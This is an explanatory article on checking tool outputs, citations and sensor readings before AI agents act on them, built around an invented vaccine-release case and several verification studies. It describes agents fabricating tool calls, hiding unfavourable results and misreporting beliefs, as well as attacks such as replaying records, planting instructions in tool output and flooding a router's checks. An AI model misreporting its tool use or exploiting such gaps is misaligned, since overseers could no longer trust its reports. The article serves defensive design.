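# Checking tool outputs, citations and sensor readings before AI agents rely on them

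## What has to be true of a piece of evidence before an agent relies on it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that produces text, chooses the next step of a task, such as which database to query, which message to send or when to stop. Because the model can only produce text, it needs other programs, called tools, to act or look things up. The agent's decisions therefore depend largely on material the model did not produce: tool results, cited studies, instrument readings and reports from other agents. Software outside the model can check some of this material before the agent relies on it.

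Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a tool call runs with Claude models. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, including the form of input each one accepts. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model either requests another tool or gives its answer. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search. The model never runs a tool itself, and the text that comes back is its only information about what happened. Every request and every result passes through another program, which can check it.

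The router, or orchestrator, is the program that passes these messages along and decides what to admit. An evidence artifact is a recorded item that someone offers in support of a claim. Alqithami (2026) calls such items "tokens" in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* and gives tool outputs, verified citations and signed sensor readings as examples. A validator is a program, another model or a person that judges whether an artifact passes.

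### The vaccine case

Take an invented case. A depot has kept a batch of vaccine in a cold room, and an agent must decide whether the depot may release it to clinics. The batch must stay between 2 and 8 °C, which Dadari and Zgibor (2021) give as the recommended range for most vaccines. The agent has three artifacts:

- A data logger, an instrument that measures and records the temperature of the cold room, reports 5.1 °C.
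- A database tool reports no excursions, meaning no periods outside the range, for the batch's time in storage.
- A cited study says that the product tolerates 12 hours at up to 25 °C.

The reading concerns the room at one moment, and the database result concerns the whole storage period. The study matters only if the database result is false and the batch left the range. That is plausible, since Dadari and Zgibor describe a "controlled temperature chain", under which the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends using vaccines kept outside 2 to 8 °C with proper monitoring. If the batch did leave the range, the decision depends on how warm it became and for how long, and none of the three artifacts contains that information.

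### Six properties of an artifact

An artifact can have or lack each of the following properties largely independently of the others.

| Property | What it requires | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The artifact has the fields, types and units that its kind calls for | A published description of the format |
| Authentic | It comes from the source it names, and nobody has altered it since | A cryptographic key, or a record that the agent cannot write to |
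| Fresh | It is recent enough for the decision at hand | A time limit, a clock, and a timestamp that the agent cannot set |
| Matching the context | It belongs to this task, object and request | Identifiers inside the protected part of the record |
| Supporting the claim | Its content bears out the claim | A fixed rule, or a judgement by a model or a person |
| Correct | What it states is true of the world | Knowledge from outside the artifact |

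Form is the easiest of these to check. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools, lets a tool publish an output schema, which lists the fields and types in its structured results. The tool's server must then return results that fit the schema. The receiving application "should" check them, but the protocol does not require it to. Suppose the logger's reading arrives as the text "5,1" with no unit, where the schema calls for a number in degrees Celsius. The reading fails the check even if it is genuine, current, from the right room and true. A router that guesses the unit instead of rejecting the reading risks a large error, since 5.1 °F is about −15 °C.

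Authenticity can also fail on its own. For example, the database query times out, but the agent still writes "no excursions" in its report. The entry has the right form, today's date and the right batch number, and it may be true, but the database never returned it. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), which proposes a protocol for messages between agents, treats an agent's own account of a tool result as weak evidence because language models sometimes report tool outcomes that did not occur. A receipt, which is a record of the call signed by a party other than the model, can show whether the reported result came from the tool.

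For freshness Alqithami gives an exact condition. If a source issued the artifact at time *s*, the decision falls at time *t* and the limit is Δ, the artifact is fresh when

0 ≤ *t* − *s* ≤ Δ.

With a limit of 15 minutes and a decision at 09:00, a reading from 08:52 passes and one from 08:40 fails. A reading timestamped 09:03 also fails, since a future time means the clock or the record is wrong. If the agent offers the database result from the previous evening, the router has to refuse it, even though it is authentic, concerns the right batch, and is still true if nothing changed overnight. The result would look the same if the cooling had failed at midnight. Ghosh describes the equivalent in software, where the sender cites a passing test run even though the code has since changed and the tests now fail.

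The choice of Δ depends on how fast the thing can change and how often the source reports. A WHO (2025) test protocol for cold-chain data loggers defines "communication latency" as the longest period allowed between a logger's data transfers. A router with a limit much shorter than that period will throw out good readings. Studies go out of date when they are retracted or when newer results appear, so *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends recording each retrieved source's validity period and whether newer evidence exists. A freshness limit also doesn't prevent double counting, because two agents can each forward the 08:52 reading within the window and a router may treat them as two measurements.

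Context match fails if the 5.1 °C reading comes from the cold room next door. The reading is authentic, fresh and accurate for that room, but the vaccine isn't in that room. The router can detect the mismatch only if the record's signature covers the room's identifier. Otherwise anyone who handles the record can relabel it.

Support is a relation between an artifact and a particular claim, so the same artifact can support one claim but not another. The 08:52 reading is genuine and supports the claim that the room is in range this morning, but it can't show that the batch stayed in range all week, because it covers only one moment. The study has similar limits. Its evidence of heat tolerance is irrelevant to a batch that froze, and its result for 12 hours at 25 °C does not cover 30.

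Finally, the evidence must be correct. Suppose the logger's sensor has drifted and reports 5.1 °C when the air is at 9.1 °C. The record has the right form, source, time and room, and its content supports the claim that the room is in range, but the batch is too warm. Alqithami classes an authentic but false tool result as a failure of meaning, and notes that a valid signature does not establish that an artifact is true. To catch the drift, a validator would need evidence from outside the record, such as a second thermometer's reading or a calibration record.

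### Hashes, signatures, logs and entailment models

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this string to a fingerprint of the file. Finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so if someone changes 5.1 to 5.2 in the logger's record, the old hash no longer matches. A hash alone doesn't protect against a forger who can replace both the record and its hash, because anyone can compute a new hash.

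A digital signature adds a secret, the private key that the logger uses to sign its record. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides assurance of origin, integrity and "non-repudiation", meaning the signer cannot credibly deny the signature later. All of this assumes that the private key has stayed secret.

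In a shared-key signature, sender and receiver hold the same secret key. The usual form is the HMAC, or hash-based message authentication code, which combines the key with a hash function. According to NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry, such codes provide authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation. They cannot provide non-repudiation because either holder of the key could have made the code. If a logger and a router share a key, the router can verify that a reading it did not write came from the logger, but an inspector who looks at the record a year later cannot tell which of the two produced it. An agent that can access the key can also make valid codes, so the code does not protect the record from that agent.

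An append-only log is a record to which its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or change an entry without being detected. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such logs for the certificates that identify websites. The operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the hashes together in pairs until one "root" hash remains, and signs that root. This structure is called a Merkle tree. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree without revealing the other entries. In the specification's example with seven entries, the proof for the fourth consists of three hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first two together, and one for the last three together. The verifier hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root. The number of hashes in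 a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

Two limits matter for the vaccine. First, a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different people, and Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. This makes the log a trusted component, meaning that the check assumes its operator is honest and does not test this. Ghosh describes a partial remedy, in which outside witnesses countersign a root only if it is consistent with every root they have seen before. Second, an inclusion proof shows that a record exists, so it cannot establish "no excursions", which is a claim that certain records do not exist. A sender who chooses which records to disclose can leave out any that show an excursion. To check the claim, someone has to get the complete list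 of entries, recompute the root from it and read every entry. Even then, they will miss an excursion that never reached the log because the logger was offline on Saturday night.

None of these techniques checks what a text means. To do that, a router can use a textual entailment model, a language model that labels a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it, or being neutral towards it. In Alqithami's design, the premise is the passage from the source and the hypothesis is the claim, written out as a sentence. The router uses a fixed version of the model and counts a label only if the model's score reaches a threshold. Given the study's sentence about 12 hours at up to 25 °C, the model should return "entails" for the claim that the product tolerates ten hours at 20 °C, "contradicts" for the claim that two hours at 20 °C ruin it, and "neutral" for a claim about freezing. The model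 can get this wrong. It also compares only the two texts, so it can label a false claim as entailed if the study's results are false. For structured tool outputs, a fixed rule is often enough, such as one that treats an excursion count of zero as support for the claim that the database holds no excursions for the batch.

### Who vouches for a statement, and whether it is true

A signature shows who vouches for a statement, not that the statement is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for digital credentials such as licences and degrees, defines a credential as "verifiable" if a verifier can check it, which does not imply that its claims are true. This distinction matters more between agents. Ghosh points out that authentication proves who sent a message when the sender is the party in doubt, and that a lying agent with its own key can sign false statements.

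Whether a signature verifies does not settle whether the signed content is reliable. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues observe in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for signed statements about products, that a signature may stop verifying at its expiry date although the signed item is still good, and may keep verifying after someone has found the information unreliable. For example, the drifting logger's signature on 5.1 °C will still verify the day after a technician discovers the fault.

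Signatures are still useful. Birkholz and colleagues say that their public record of signed statements does not prevent dishonest issuers but holds them accountable, and signatures do something similar for the depot. The depot can rule out anyone without the key as the author of the reading, and once the fault is found, it knows which logger to repair and which other batches to recheck. How much a passed check should raise confidence in the batch depends on the error rates of the logger and the validator. A genuine tool output can also contain hostile instructions, such as a command in a database comment field to release the batch, and validity checks do not remove them.

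## How does a router decide which evidence to admit?

Each of these checks tests one property of one artifact. A router also needs rules for combining the checks and for what happens to the agent's answer when an artifact passes or fails. Alqithami puts both rules into a contract that the system's designer publishes before the task begins. The contract states which evidence permits which change of answer, and the router applies it to every incoming message. It is meant to stop agents from changing their answers only because other agents sound confident or outnumber them.

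### What the designer fixes in advance

The router keeps a list of candidate answers with a probability for each, which together form the belief state. For the depot, the candidates could be "the batch stayed in range" and "the batch left the range". The probabilities in this list need not match anything inside the language model, and Alqithami does not assume that a model's stated confidence is trustworthy.

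The contract contains:

- triggers, which are conditions on a message and its artifacts, such as "a valid artifact contradicts the claim that the batch stayed in range";
- an update rule for each trigger, which turns the old probabilities into new ones;
- a priority order, which decides between triggers when several hold at once;
- a fallback, which the router applies when no trigger holds or a check fails.

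Fixing the triggers early prevents anyone from deciding afterwards to count convenient readings and ignore inconvenient ones. But a designer cannot foresee every kind of evidence. If a technician submits a signed photograph of frozen vials and no trigger covers photographs, the router will ignore it. Alqithami suggests adding a low-priority trigger for valid artifacts that fit no other trigger, with an update rule that either leaves the belief unchanged or weakens it. Alqithami also suggests that, in many settings, the conditions for raising confidence should be stricter than those for lowering it.

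### From a new artifact to a new belief

Suppose a second agent queries the depot's database again, and the result lists an excursion to 11 °C on Saturday night. The router first looks up the artifact's type, which determines the fields it must have. A tool result must have the tool's name, a hash of the input, the output and its hash, a timestamp and a signature. The input matters because the result depends on the query. A query that covered only weekdays would have returned a genuine "no excursions". A retrieved passage must have identifiers for its source and a hash of its text. A label from an entailment model is also an artifact. It must include the claim, the label, the model's confidence, and hashes that identify the model and the context.

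The validity test checks the form, the signature and a condition specific to the type of evidence. For example, the router may rerun a deterministic tool and compare the outputs, or check that a label comes from the agreed version of the entailment model. The designer has to add separate conditions for freshness and context match to the triggers or the validity test. Otherwise, last month's excursion record for another batch could change the answer.

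Next, the router labels the artifact as supporting or contradicting the candidate answers. Here, any excursion contradicts "the batch stayed in range". The router then tests the triggers against the whole message and selects the highest-priority trigger that holds.

It must also have a witness, which is a non-empty set of valid artifacts from the current message that justifies the selected trigger. The trigger has to hold both for the witness alone and for the whole message. For example, a trigger might require one reading inside the range and none outside it. The 5.1 °C reading satisfies this trigger by itself, but a message that also contains a reading of 9.1 °C does not. A router that checked only the witness would let the sender hide the warmer reading.

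The router applies the update rule if every test succeeds and the fallback if any test fails. After a failure, Alqithami's reference implementation does not try lower-priority triggers, so if the router cannot verify a contradiction, it does not then consider a supporting artifact in the same message.

Finally, the router logs the message's artifacts and their labels, the versions of the contract and the validators, the proposed update, the decision and its reason, and the resulting belief. It also logs rounds that end in the fallback. An auditor may need artifacts outside the witness to recompute the belief, because the update rule may depend on them. If the fallback never changes the leading answer, the auditor can trace every change in that answer to the artifacts that permitted it.

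The contract determines whether persuasive wording has any effect. If the triggers, the update rules and the router's decision use only the valid artifacts, two messages with the same artifacts have the same effect, whoever sent them and however they are worded. A trigger such as "a valid artifact arrives from the head pharmacist" breaks this property because it depends on the sender. A designer who wants the pharmacist's identity to count should require it in signed form, as evidence that the router can check.

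### A worked example

Alqithami works an example about a news claim, and its numbers fit the claim that the batch stayed in range equally well. The router starts with a probability *p* of 0.6 for that claim. An agent then sends a message saying that everyone agrees the claim is false, and attaches no evidence. No trigger can hold, so the router applies the fallback, here "skeptical dilution", which mixes the belief with an even split between the answers:

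*p*′ = (1 − λ)*p* + λ/2.

With λ = 0.1, this gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. The leading answer stays the same and the confidence falls slightly. A message that everyone agrees the claim is true would have lowered it by the same amount. Each further message without evidence moves the belief a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so ten in a row would take it from 0.6 to about 0.535, and no number of them could push it below 0.5.

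Next comes a valid artifact that contradicts the claim. The update rule for this trigger is

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + 4(1 − *p*)),

which gives 0.59 / (0.59 + 4 × 0.41) ≈ 0.265. In terms of odds, the rule divides by four, from about 1.44 to 1 down to 0.36 to 1. The leading answer is now that the claim is false. The factor of four is the designer's choice, not an estimate from the error rates of the evidence, so 0.265 shows how the contract works and is not a measured chance that the batch stayed in range.

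### Why fresh evidence can still count twice

The freshness condition, 0 ≤ *t* − *s* ≤ Δ, gives every artifact an expiry time of *s* + Δ. If the depot's limit is 30 minutes and the database issued the excursion record at 08:40, the router will not admit the record after 09:10. Resending it does not help, because changing the timestamp would invalidate the signature. After 09:10, replay alone cannot satisfy any trigger that requires fresh evidence if no newer artifact exists.

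Before 09:10, however, every copy of the record passes, because the condition does not check whether the record has already been used. If a router applied the update rule above to three copies in turn, the belief would fall from 0.59 to 0.265, then to 0.083 and 0.022, even though all three copies report the same measurement. Alqithami lists three remedies: removing duplicates, keeping a protected ledger of artifacts already used, and choosing an update rule that gives the same result however often an artifact arrives. Such a rule can recompute the belief each time from the starting value and the set of distinct artifacts.

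*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a protocol for proving to a remote verifier what software a client runs. The verifier issues a value, called a nonce, for each request. It must accept only evidence containing a nonce it issued, and it must never accept the same nonce twice. The paper treats these two requirements as separate properties to prove.

A ledger of used nonces would grow without limit, so Ghosh combines it with a time window. By default, the receiver refuses messages with timestamps more than 300 seconds from its own clock and remembers up to 4,096 nonces per sender. When the list overflows, the receiver drops the nonce that arrived first and refuses any later message from that sender with a timestamp at or before that of the dropped nonce. After a restart with an empty memory, it refuses everything signed before the restart. Some legitimate messages fail as a result, and their senders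 have to ask for new ones.

A new message can carry old evidence. Ghosh therefore recommends an age limit on the oldest record in the evidence, since a sender can always add newer ones. The receiver should also refuse evidence from before the last known change to whatever the evidence describes. At the depot, it would refuse even a five-minute-old reading if the reading came from before the latest power cut.

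A missing nonce check is easy to overlook because a replayed record is otherwise valid. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes such a case in software that verifies signed reports about a machine's state. The software checked the signature and the reported state but never the nonce, so it accepted an exact copy of an old report. With the nonce check added, it rejected the same copy.

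A model may not notice by itself that a tool result belongs to a different task. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents genuine, unaltered results from the wrong task. In one example, an agent that was supposed to cancel order 2941 received the status of order 1837 and cancelled order 1837 instead. The experiment covered eight models, three software frameworks and seven kinds of task, with ten trials for each combination. On average, 64.9% of trials ended in a wrong final state, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This kind of error can occur without an attacker, since caches and recovery software can also deliver a result to the wrong task.

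Agents had even more trouble with faulty results when those results were about the right object. In a file-sharing task, the researchers replayed results after the situation had changed, after the agent had already acted on them, or in the wrong order. For each of these faults, at least 21 of the 24 combinations of model and framework failed in every trial. Telling the model about the problem helped only partly. In tests with GPT-5.5, labelling a very old result as old reduced the error rate from 100% to 60%, and stating that someone had revoked the authorization reduced it to 20%.

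Zhi and colleagues then tried three checks outside the model:

- matching each result to the identifier of the call that produced it;
- attaching a ticket that permits a single use;
- recording a version number for the state of the object and refusing actions based on an older version.

Each check eliminated wrong final states without blocking any legitimate action. A simpler check, which compared only the object's identifier, stopped results about the wrong object but let through duplicate results about the right one. These trials used one model, one framework and two kinds of task, so they show that the checks work as intended but provide little evidence of how often they would fail in wider use. For the depot, they suggest that the router should tie each result to a particular request as well as checking the batch number.

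### Who computes the new belief

An agent could submit a valid witness and then report a belief that does not follow from it. Alqithami compares three designs that handle this differently.

| Design | Who computes the new belief | What the check leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gate only | The agent | The validators, the gate, and the agent's arithmetic |
| Proof-carrying update | The agent, which attaches a proof | The validators, the proof system and the program that checks the proof |
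| State-holding router | The router | The validators, and the router's code and stored state |

If the router is only a gate, the agent could attach the genuine record of Saturday's excursion and report a belief of 0.95 that the batch stayed in range. The gate would confirm that the record permits an update and accept the number. In the proof-carrying design, the agent must also supply a mathematical proof that applying the update rule to the earlier belief gives the reported number. The paper leaves open which proof system to use. A state-holding router, the paper's default, avoids the problem by storing the belief and doing the arithmetic itself. There is little reason to have the agent compute a rule as simple as dividing odds by four.

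All three designs depend on the validators, and none controls the model's private reasoning. Alqithami's reference router uses the state-holding design. It treats its validators as trusted, implements no signatures and keeps a log that an intruder could alter, so it demonstrates the admission logic but not its security.

*Janus* (2026) adds some of the missing protection for agents that can take actions such as making payments. It holds back an action until the record of the decision permitting it is safely stored in an append-only log, where each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The program that makes the decision reads only from this log, so an auditor can later examine the same inputs. Such protection seems uncommon. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems record their evidence and actions, found that existing systems often record sources or tool calls,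 but the descriptions it reviewed do not establish that these records are protected against tampering.

### Five possible causes of a first error

Suppose the router's leading answer is correct at the start, every trigger requires a valid artifact, the gate refuses empty witnesses, and the fallback never changes the leading answer. Alqithami proves that when the router first moves to a wrong answer, at least one of the following has happened:

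1. The new belief differs from what the update rule or the fallback gives. For example, the agent misreported the number and a gate-only design let it through.
2. The router accepted a witness that should have failed, because an artifact was invalid, the trigger did not hold on the whole message, or another trigger had priority.
3. An artifact in the witness was stale or belonged to another context, such as the cold room next door.
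4. An artifact passed all of these checks but pointed to the wrong answer, as the reading from the drifted logger does.
5. The artifacts were sound but the update rule was bad. For example, the designer reversed the rule for excursions, so that a true excursion record raised the belief that the batch stayed in range.

Several causes can occur together, and an auditor cannot tell from the list which ones apply. With a complete log, the auditor can find a wrong calculation, a bad witness or a stale artifact, but not a drifted logger. If the arithmetic was right, the first error must have occurred in a step where the router accepted evidence, so the auditor can skip the rounds that ended in the fallback. This result does not apply to a router that starts with the wrong answer.

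### EvidenceNet: a gate on live networks

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested a similar gate, called EvidenceNet, on small live computer networks. Each agent controlled one device. The "routers" in this paper are devices that forward network traffic, not programs that admit evidence. A successful command on one device does not show that the others responded as intended, so the system had to decide when the whole job was done.

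EvidenceNet also starts from a contract, which lists the observations the job requires and, for each one, the device that must supply it, the exact query and the condition for success. After the agents make their changes, a trusted program runs the queries and stores each answer with its source, the command and a hash of the output. The gate declares the job complete only if every required record is present, matches its request, is current and meets its condition. A language model must also approve the records, but it cannot overrule a failed check. The gate runs again immediately before the final submission.

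Freshness here depends on events rather than elapsed time. Each successful configuration command raises a counter called the "epoch", and all records from earlier epochs become stale. The depot could raise a similar counter each time someone opens the cold room's door. An epoch catches a change from a minute ago that a 15-minute limit would miss, but only if the system records the change. A cooling unit that fails silently would not raise the counter, and EvidenceNet likewise misses changes that bypass its own interfaces.

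In their main test of the evidence checks, Zhang and colleagues replayed each of three successful runs three times under five conditions. They compared the gate's deterministic checks with a judge that was given only the content of the records.

| Evidence | Actual state of the network | Admitted on content alone | Admitted by deterministic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Working | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
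| From the wrong device | Working | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Substituted record | Working | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Stale, from before a fault | Faulty | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Current, from after the fault | Faulty | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The content judge handled the 9 clean cases and the 9 cases with current faults correctly, but it admitted all 27 cases with wrong-source, substituted or stale evidence. The deterministic checks refused all 27. In 18 of these the network was working, so the content judge happened to be right, though the evidence did not establish the answer, and the checks held up a job that had succeeded. In the other 9, the stale cases, the network was broken and the content judge declared it finished. The sample is small, because all 45 cases come from three runs. The altered evidence consisted of records from a program that reported honestly, and a device that reported a false state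 would have passed.

In this test, the full system made the same decisions as the deterministic checks alone, so the language model added nothing. In another test, the researchers altered 24 sets of records to introduce four kinds of defect that a reader could see but the gate's rules did not cover, such as an observation that a later one contradicted. Two model validators, based on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 sets, while a program with rules for these four kinds of defect refused them all. Because the researchers wrote those rules for defects they had planted, the result shows that code handles known defects well, but not that it would find unknown ones. Stronger models might also do better.

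A strict gate is useful only if the system collects evidence that can satisfy it. Of 45 other runs, 32 ended with a working network. A judge given only the commands and their immediate results admitted none of the 32, since a record of accepted commands does not show the final state. EvidenceNet queried the devices after the changes and admitted exactly those 32. After a refusal, the system can also attempt a repair instead of stopping. With one repair attempt, the agents fixed the network in all nine runs with a planted fault, although each time they sent commands to all three devices when only one was faulty.

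### What checking costs

Ghosh measured about a millisecond per message to verify a signed record, so 500 messages would take around half a second. Entailment models and searches through combinations of artifacts add to this time.

If only one of a message's *N* artifacts matters, a router that checks everything makes *N* checks. If the order is random, a router that stops once it finds the relevant artifact averages (*N* + 1)/2 checks, or 50 for 99 artifacts. A hostile sender can put the relevant artifact last and force all 99 checks. Early stopping also works only for the trigger with the highest priority. If contradictions have the highest priority, the depot's router can act on the first valid excursion record it finds, but it must rule out contradictions in the rest of the message before it accepts a supporting artifact.

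Some triggers need several artifacts together, such as an excursion record, a calibration certificate and a study of the product's heat tolerance. With 100 artifacts, a simple search for three that fit could try a million combinations. If the agent must name the three, the router only needs to check those. The router can also store the result of a signature check, but it has to test freshness and context each time.

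Alqithami recommends a checking budget, which limits the work per round. When the router reaches the limit, it logs this and either applies the fallback or defers the decision. The budget keeps a flood of irrelevant artifacts from blocking the system, but an attacker who wants the batch released could send so many genuine, irrelevant readings that the router never reaches the excursion record. If the leading answer is already "the batch stayed in range", the fallback will keep it. The depot should hold the batch whenever the budget runs out, whatever the leading answer is.

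### The price of a strict gate

A fallback that keeps the earlier answer preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. Alqithami shows this with recorded answers to 3,000 questions from KAIROS, a benchmark of how language models respond to pressure from other agents. GPT-4o answered 72.4% correctly by itself and 69.8% after seeing other agents' answers and reflecting on them. None of the exchanges contained evidence that a router could validate, so a strict gate would have blocked all 697 changes of answer. Of these, 327 went from right to wrong, 249 from wrong to right, and 121 from one wrong answer to another. The gate would have given 78 more correct answers overall, but only by returning the first answer every time. With a model whose first answers were worse, the same rule could easily have blocked more corrections than errors.

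In a simulation from the same paper, twenty agents, each with an even chance of favouring the wrong answer at first, exchanged opinions for ten rounds without evidence. When every agent heard every other and an update rule amplified their confidence, the whole group ended up confidently wrong in 48.8% of 500 trials. With the strict gate this never happened, but the agents were no more accurate than at the start because each kept its first answer.

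A gate can reject too much of the available evidence. In Alqithami's SciFact experiment, which used real scientific passages, the gain over the model's first answers was statistically inconclusive. A router that misses valid evidence delays a correction, and a contract that is too narrow can prevent it altogether. For example, if the depot's contract admits only signed database records, even a technician's clear observation that the cooling unit is switched off cannot change the leading answer.

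Dilution lessens this only if the depot's decision depends on the probability, not just on which answer is most probable. Suppose the depot releases a batch only when the belief that it stayed in range is at least 0.95, and the router wrongly starts at 0.97. With λ = 0.1, the technician's unsigned message lowers the belief to 0.923, which is enough to stop the release. If the depot acted only on the most probable answer, it would still release the batch.

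## Did the tool run, and did it return what the agent reports?

An agent may report that it checked the database and found no excursions when the query never ran, or when it returned three excursions. The agent may also have run two queries and reported only the more favourable result. Receipts, the signed records of tool calls, can expose all three problems.

### What each field of a receipt exposes

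*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues a receipt for every tool call. Its runtime, the program that runs the calls, does this part of the router's job. For the depot's query, the receipt's main fields would work as follows.

| Field | Content | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A value unique to this call | A call that never ran, because no receipt has the identifier the agent cites |
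| Tool name | The temperature database | A web search that the agent presents as a database query |
| Input hash | Hash of the batch number and dates | A query for another batch, or for weekdays only |
| Output hash | Hash of the returned result | A result that someone changed after the call |
| Time | When the call took place | An old query that the agent presents as new |
| Signature | A code computed from these fields with a secret key | A receipt that someone without the key made or altered |

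The hashes are useful only if everyone writes the data the same way before hashing it. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), a proposed receipt format, gives the example of the word "hello", which has one hash as plain text and another with its quotation marks. The format specifies which version to hash. It also puts the fields of structured data in a standard order, so two programs that list the batch number and the dates in different orders still get the same hash.

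Hashing keeps the result out of the receipt, but it does not hide a result that is easy to guess. If the output is only a temperature between 0 and 25 °C with one decimal place, there are 251 possibilities, and anyone with the receipt can hash them all to see which one matches.

A verifier can use a hash to confirm a result but cannot recover the result from it. To check the claim "three excursions", the verifier needs the original output or a summary of it. NabaOS therefore adds the number of results and a list of facts, such as names, dates and prices, which code written for each tool extracts from the output. Basu writes that the signature protects the count, but the published formula covers only the five other fields in the table. Anyone able to edit the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 0 without invalidating the signature. The verifier would notice only by recounting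 from the original output, whose hash is signed. A designer who adopts this format should also sign the count and the facts.

Unless every tool call gets a receipt, a missing receipt does not show that the call never ran. NabaOS issues exactly one receipt per call and keeps the complete list for the session. The list also makes it possible to detect when an agent queried the database twice but left out the result that showed an excursion, because one receipt has no matching claim.

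An outsider who receives only some of the receipts can't always tell that others are missing. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) lets each receipt include a hash of the previous one. Removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain, but removing receipts from the end leaves a shorter chain that still passes verification. Farley points out that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would prefer to hide. To detect its removal, a verifier needs a signed statement of the chain's length and final hash, stored where the operator can't rewrite it.

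### Where the key has to be

An agent with access to the signing key could sign a receipt for a call that never ran. NabaOS therefore gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but neither the key nor the full receipt.

If the agent can run code in the process that holds the key, that code may be able to read the key from memory, even if the key is kept out of the model's prompt. In Maxwell (2026), *Epistemic Guard*, a separate program holds the key and relays messages between the agent and the servers that run its tools. Before this proxy starts a tool server, it removes the key from the settings the server would inherit, so a compromised server cannot sign receipts either. If the key is in a file, the proxy also needs its own user account, since other programs under the same account could read the file.

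The proxy must also be the agent's only route to its tools. An agent with direct command-line access can bypass the proxy, which will then have no receipt for those actions.

Farley requires verifiers to obtain the public key through a trusted channel outside the receipt. Otherwise, a forger could sign a fake receipt with a new key and include the matching public key, and the signature would verify.

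NabaOS uses a shared-key signature, so anyone who can check its receipts can also forge them. Epistemic Guard avoids this with public-key signatures. In both systems, whoever controls the signing program can still sign a false receipt.

### NabaOS: checking claims by their source

NabaOS asks the model to add a list of its factual claims to each answer, with the kind of source for each claim and the identifier of the relevant receipt. Basu takes the kinds from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the ways in which people come to know things. The software then applies a different check to each:

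- for direct tool output, it compares the claim with the count and facts in the receipt;
- for an inference, it checks that the facts the model started from are in the receipt;
- for an analogy or comparison, it checks that the comparison is valid;
- for a statement from an outside source, it checks that the agent fetched that source;
- for a claim that nothing was found, it checks that the tool returned zero results;
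- for a claim without evidence, it warns the user that it cannot verify the claim.

At the depot, the claim "no excursions" passes only if the query's receipt has a count of zero. For an inference such as "the cooling unit is reliable", the software can confirm that the temperature readings behind it exist, but it does not check whether the conclusion follows from them.

Basu reports that Claude supplies the list about 92% of the time, GPT-4 about 88% and open-weight models about 85%. NabaOS treats an answer without the list as having no evidence. A model could also deliberately mislabel an inference as direct output, but the software can still compare stated counts and cited identifiers with the receipts.

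Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios with simulated tool outputs, in English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish. Six hundred contained correct answers. Basu injected an error into each of the other 1,200, using six types of error with 200 examples each.

| Injected error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
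| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Invented source address | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but since the six groups are equal in size, the overall rate should equal their average, which is about 87%. Both figures are well above those of the alternatives in the same test. A classifier trained on features of the answer found 68% of the errors, and asking the model twice and flagging the differences found 45%. NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the correct answers, compared with 10% for the classifier and 12% for asking twice. It added about 12 milliseconds per answer.

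The system missed 5.8% of the fabricated calls, even though looking up an identifier that does not exist should always expose the fabrication. The misses presumably happen before the lookup, when the software works out what the answer claims. Basu traces some errors in Chinese to this step, where the software misread large numbers because Chinese groups them in ten-thousands.

Some agents run tools on systems outside the runtime's control, so the runtime cannot issue receipts for those calls. NabaOS instead fetches every web address the agent cites, which caught 78.4% of the invented ones. Fetching can fail because a site limits requests, blocks a region or has changed the page. A successful fetch shows only that the page exists now, not that the agent read it.

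Because Basu planted the errors, the right verdict for each scenario was known and every method was tested on the same cases. The test therefore shows that comparing answers with receipts finds these six kinds of discrepancy more often than examining the text alone. But the planted errors suit the detector. To simulate a fabricated call, Basu inserted an identifier that matched no receipt, which is what the software looks for. A real model might instead cite the genuine receipt of a different query, describe a call without citing any receipt, or paraphrase a result in a subtly misleading way, which Basu acknowledges the receipts may not reveal.

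The test also can't show how often agents make such errors, because Basu inserted them into two thirds of the scenarios. Measuring the real rate would require comparing what agents write in ordinary work with complete logs of their tool calls.

### Epistemic Guard: what happened to the call

Maxwell's proxy distinguishes four outcomes of a call:

- the tool finished normally;
- the tool ran and reported an error;
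- the server rejected the request before running the tool, for example because an argument was invalid;
- the server crashed during the call.

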